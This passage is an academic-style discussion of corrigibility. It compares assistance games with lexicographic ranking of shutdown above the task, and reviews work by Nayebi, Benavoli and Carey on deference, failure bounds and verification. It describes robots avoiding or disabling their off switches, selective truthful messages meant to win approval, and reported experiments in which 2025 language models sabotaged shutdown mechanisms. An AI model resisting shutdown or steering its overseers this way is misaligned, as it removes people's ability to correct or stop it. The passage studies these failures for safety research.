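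A designer can add a bonus for actions that are likely to reduce the robot's uncertainty. The robot will then ask questions, but it gets the same bonus for a question about Martians as for an equally informative one about dinner. To value a question by how the answer would change its actions, the robot has to work out what it would do after each possible answer, including answers to later questions, which means solving the full assistance POMDP again. Looking only one question ahead takes far less computation and is enough in the pie and lava examples, where the robot needs only one answer.

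### Does an assistance game remove the motive to deceive?

Raters can give high marks to bad work that looks good, so an assistant trained on ratings can gain by misleading them. *AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games remove this motive, because the assistant's reward depends on the true θ rather than on anyone's opinion of the result. Within the model, the argument is sound for deception that leaves the human worse off, but it doesn't cover all deception. Emmons and colleagues' assistant was maximising the true reward when it disguised one computer as another to find out what a person wanted.

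The argument also assumes that the true reward can be computed during training. This was easy in Minecraft because the simulator had the plan of the house. For language models, a second model would judge the work against a description of the task, and *AssistanceZero* makes the weaker claim that there would be "less incentive for deception". It calls for a judge as powerful as the assistant, since an assistant that could fool the judge would again have an incentive to deceive. The description also has to include what the person cares about, since the assistant gets no reward for being honest about anything the judge doesn't check.

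The model of the human has to be accurate too. Suppose simulated users discount everything an assistant tells them, so that "certain" makes them about 80% confident. An assistant trying to convey 80% confidence will learn to say "certain". This will mislead real users who take the word literally, even though the assistant had no motive to deceive anyone.

Finally, θ is fixed in a CIRL game, so the assistant can't gain by changing what the person wants. But people's preferences do change, and an assistant trained with rewards for satisfying whatever the user wants at the end of a conversation could get a higher reward by persuading the user to want something easier to provide.

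The Minecraft experiments don't test the claim about deception because they didn't include an RLHF assistant. The researchers did not train one, partly because raters would have had to judge single moves, such as whether stepping left was more useful than stepping up. They used an imitation-based assistant for comparison instead, which had no raters to deceive because it never learned from ratings.

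## Ranking shutdown above the task by rule

In an assistance game, a robot has a reason to defer because it is uncertain about θ, and that reason can vanish if its prior excludes the true value. A designer can instead impose deference by ranking obedience to a shutdown order above everything else the robot does.

### Lexicographic priority

Under a *lexicographic* ranking, a lower-ranked aim matters only when choosing among options that are equal on every higher-ranked aim. In a dictionary, for example, a word's second letter affects its place only among words with the same first letter.

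Suppose the kitchen robot ranks obeying orders first and dinner second, and the human has just told it to stop. Stopping scores (1, 0) and finishing the curry scores (0, 10), where the first number is for obedience and the second is for dinner. The robot stops, and it would still stop if the curry scored a million. When nobody has told it to stop, soup and curry both score 1 for obedience, so it cooks whichever dinner scores higher.

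Giving the robot a bonus for obedience doesn't have quite the same effect as ranking obedience above the task. If obeying earns 100 points and each dinner earns 10, the robot will give up one dinner to obey, but it will ignore the order if that lets it cook eleven. A larger finite bonus only raises the number of dinners needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would leave an obedient robot with no reason to prefer a good dinner worth 10 points to a poor one worth 5, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 5.

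Ordinary numbers are *Archimedean*, meaning that enough copies of any positive amount add up to more than any other amount. Preferences that break this rule, like the ranking above, are non-Archimedean. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe shutdown needs such preferences. In their version of the assistance game, each option combines a task choice with staying on or shutting down, and the human's message includes an instruction to do one or the other. The robot must never block a shutdown the human asked for or cause one the human didn't ask for, and preferences about the task must be independent of preferences about shutdown.

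Benavoli and colleagues prove that when shutdown ranks above the task, the utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part, and the shutdown part must depend on the human's instruction. A robot that always prefers to stay on will block shutdowns, and one that always prefers to be off will cause them. If the training data doesn't record what the human had ordered, the robot will learn whichever of these fixed preferences is more common in the data. They therefore suggest building in the shutdown part and learning only the task part from people's choices.

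### Why obedience alone is not enough

The simplest way to rank shutdown above the task is to hard-code a rule that the robot shuts down when told to. Carey tried this in the game where a sign error corrupts the robot's reward function 10% of the time. The rule raised the achievable expected reward from below zero to 0.9, because the human could get 1 from a working robot and switch off a faulty one. But when Carey added a path that avoided the place where the switch works, the faulty robot took it, and the expected reward fell below zero again.

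Rewarding the robot for shutting down didn't help, since a robot that was working properly then shut down too. Carey also tried giving it exactly the reward it expected from continuing. That worked only when avoiding the switch brought a small loss. When avoiding the switch brought a small gain, say from reusing its parts, the robot avoided it.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues had set five criteria that cover these failures. A corrigible robot should shut down when asked, leave people free to ask, not bring about its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its job. Nayebi proved that no single reward function can meet all five in every POMDP of a certain kind. The robot maximises the discounted sum of one reward R(s, a), and the problem has three special features:

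- One action shuts the robot down, after which it earns 0 forever.
- Another tampers with the reward, replacing every later reward with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one.
- In some states that people regard as catastrophic, R is positive.

The proof is short. The robot won't shut down if it expects more than 0 from continuing, and tampering earns more than any honest course of action. In some of these problems, the robot can reach a large reward only by passing through a catastrophe.

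The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. In a CIRL game, tampering with the robot's records doesn't change θ, so it earns no reward, and an order to stop can lower the expected value of continuing below 0. The theorem is a good argument against maximising a measured stand-in, but not against assistance games.

The number of reward terms also matters less than the theorem suggests. Nayebi's own robot has five terms, but it maximises their weighted sum, which is a single number. It avoids the result because some of the terms reward it for leaving people in control, and because nothing in the game can overwrite that number with a larger one.

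### Five ranked terms

Nayebi starts from Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, in which each side may see things the other doesn't, and lets the robot send messages. The terms, in order of rank, are:

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's answer, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Switch access | 0 if the robot's move leaves the chance that the switch works unchanged, down to −1 if not |
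| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | 0 if the move leaves a list of other measures unchanged, down to −1 if not |
| Task | between −B and B |

Each term has a weight, and the gaps between the weights enforce the ranking. Suppose B = 10, impact is all or nothing, and the weights are 300, 150, 140, 100 and 1. A robot that waits when it would have acted gains 600 from the first term. Waiting never disables the switch, so the most the robot could lose is 280 on truthfulness, 100 on impact and 20 on the task, a total of 400. Waiting therefore scores at least 200 more than acting. Similar calculations give margins of 160 for telling the truth and 80 for low impact.

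In one round, then, the best policy always waits, tells the truth and keeps its impact low, whatever each side can see and however often the human errs. The rules of the game make the human's "off" take effect, and the theorem shows that the robot leaves the human the choice. Nayebi's assistant would therefore always ask in the file-deletion example. If the assistant has no way to send messages, always asking earns less than the best policy for that example.

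### Errors in the terms

A real robot would have to learn these terms, and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact in a single round:

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_plan + 4ε_model)

The Δs are the three margins, ε_plan is the value lost through imperfect planning, and ε_model is the largest error in the weighted sum.

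With the margins above, the first bracket is about 0.024. Suppose planning is perfect and the task term is exact, but each of the other four terms can be off by 0.01. Their weights add up to 690, so the weighted sum can be off by 6.9, and the bound on failure is 66%. Errors of 0.001 lower the bound to 6.6%. Larger weights help little, because they magnify the errors along with the margins. These are upper bounds, and the true failure rates may be far lower, but the guarantee is only useful if the terms are very accurate.

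They also have to be accurate everywhere. The paper's abstract uses mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible history. A learned measure of deference could have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in the rare cases when somebody tries to use the off switch.

### Several steps

Over a longer task, a robot may break a rule once in order to keep it more often later, even if its only reward is the deference term. Suppose the human is about to switch the robot off, which would end its rewards, but the robot can permanently disable the switch with one unapproved action. Waiting earns 1 and then nothing. Disabling the switch earns −1 now and 1 for waiting at every later step, for a total of −1 + 9 = 8 when γ = 0.9. A robot that maximizes only total deference therefore has a reason to disable its own off switch. Ranking deference above the task doesn't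 remove that reason, because the task reward plays no part in this calculation.

Nayebi's multi-step theorem excludes such cases by requiring each margin to exceed anything the robot could gain later. If impact is all or nothing, a designer can choose weights that meet this requirement only when γ is below 1/3, which means a reward two steps away counts for less than a ninth of the same reward now. For robots with a higher γ, Nayebi proposes capping rewards, but doesn't show how a cap would limit later gains without also shrinking the margins. A designer could avoid the problem by forbidding unapproved actions at each step separately, which is a constraint rather than a term to maximise.

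Even for an impatient robot, the bound on failure is still proportional to the error but grows exponentially with the number of steps. At γ = 0.3, the bound for ten steps is about 73,000 times the bound for one. Nayebi also measures how much control people have lost on a scale from 0 to 1. Provided the robot breaks no rule, the probability that this measure gets close to 1 is only weakly bounded, at 95% over ten steps and 99.95% over a thousand.

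The corresponding guarantee that people benefit is weaker still. It requires the expected task reward in every safe round to be at least B, the highest possible reward, and even then it allows no error. If the terms are perfectly accurate and the time horizon is short enough, the robot does satisfy all the safety criteria at every step. Its successors do too, because the game makes them inherit its values.

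### Checking that a robot will obey

Someone might alter the robot after its designers finish it, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every robot and environment, whether the robot will ever break the rules. The proof uses a robot that runs an arbitrary program and breaks the rules only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. People may still be able to prove that a particular, simply built robot is safe.

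A tester can simulate the robot many times over a fixed number of steps and count the violations. Nayebi shows that this takes polynomial time and needn't reveal the robot's internal workings. But the test in the proof passes any robot whose estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so it would usually pass one that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs. Rare failures take many more runs to find. A tester needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that happens once in 10,000 runs.

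### What ranking asks of the designer

Ranking deference above the task means the designer no longer needs a correct prior over everything the human might want, but a mistake in what remains can be just as serious. If Carey's sign error corrupts the task term, the robot proposes bad actions but still waits for an answer. The same error in the deference term gives the robot +1 for acting without approval, so it never waits.

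Some of those things are hard to define. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" above its errands might refuse to drive. They think shutdown is easier, because the order is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But access to the switch raises the same difficulty, since a strict ranking forbids cooking if it lowers the chance that the switch works by even one in a billion. For the impact term, Nayebi suggests ignoring changes below some threshold, but a robot could then do a lot of damage through many small steps that each fall under it.

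Developers also have to make the ranking part of what the robot optimises, not just tell the robot about it. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages. Nayebi at first proposed measuring deference in language models by the probability they assign to a stop token, but says in a later version of the paper that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current models.

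### Obeying people who are wrong

Defenders of assistance games can object that a robot ranking shutdown above its task will obey even when obeying does harm. It would wait for instructions from a toddler in a self-driving car, and it would ask people who are more likely to be wrong than it is. Nayebi gives a case in which an action is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The robot waits for permission, gets it, and takes the more harmful action. Nayebi's guarantee that the robot does no harm on average in a single round holds only if stopping is itself harmless on average and the human says no whenever stopping looks better.

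The opposite objection is that uncertainty produces deference only in a robot that is already trying to serve people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls this a difficult open problem and offers a way to add corrigibility to any goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defends the CIRL approach on the grounds that an agent that cares about human preferences will also care about disobeying an order that expresses them. It concedes that an agent that cares little about those preferences would care little about disobeying. The defence therefore covers a robot whose values are roughly right, but people most need the off switch when the robot's values are wrong. In that case, ranking shutdown above the task is the better protection, as long as the top-ranked terms are sound.

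### Learning underneath the ranking

Ranking does not make the robot learn. Suppose its task term is a fixed reward that favours curry, but the human wants soup. The robot proposes curry, the human says no, and the robot obeys. At the next step it proposes curry again, because it treats the refusal as a command and not as evidence of what the human wants. It also has no reason to ask. Ranking secures the first of the four incentives more firmly than uncertainty does, since the robot defers even when it is certain, but it supplies neither the second nor the third.

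The fourth is also at risk. Among messages that are true and have low impact, Nayebi's robot picks the one that leads to the highest expected task reward. If the task term overrates a harmful action, the robot will tend to pick the message most likely to win approval for it. It can do this without lying, by choosing which true things to mention.

A designer can recover much of this by making the lowest term an assistance game, with the robot uncertain about θ. The robot must then obey an order to stop, and it also learns something about dinner from the order. Benavoli and colleagues do this by keeping the shutdown instruction on the top level, assuming that people make no mistakes about it, and letting the robot learn the task from people's noisy choices on the level below.

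A person's choices may not fit any single reward function. Someone who cares about both taste and health may find a tasty curry and a healthy soup incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Such preferences are *incomplete*. If the robot requires an answer, the person may say curry 60% of the time and soup 40%, depending on which concern weighs more at that moment. A robot that fits one reward function to these answers will treat the soup answers as mistakes, though the person has made none. If it is also sure of its estimate, it will stop asking.

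Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer "I can't compare these" and have the robot learn several reward functions. The robot then counts one option as better than another only if the reward functions together support this, for example if the option is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. They prove that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than another option in this sense. This is weaker than the original result because acting without asking may not be worse than deferring either, in which case the robot has no reason to prefer one to the other. Learning several reward functions also takes more data than learning one, though Benavoli and colleagues expect the extra uncertainty to make the robot defer more often.
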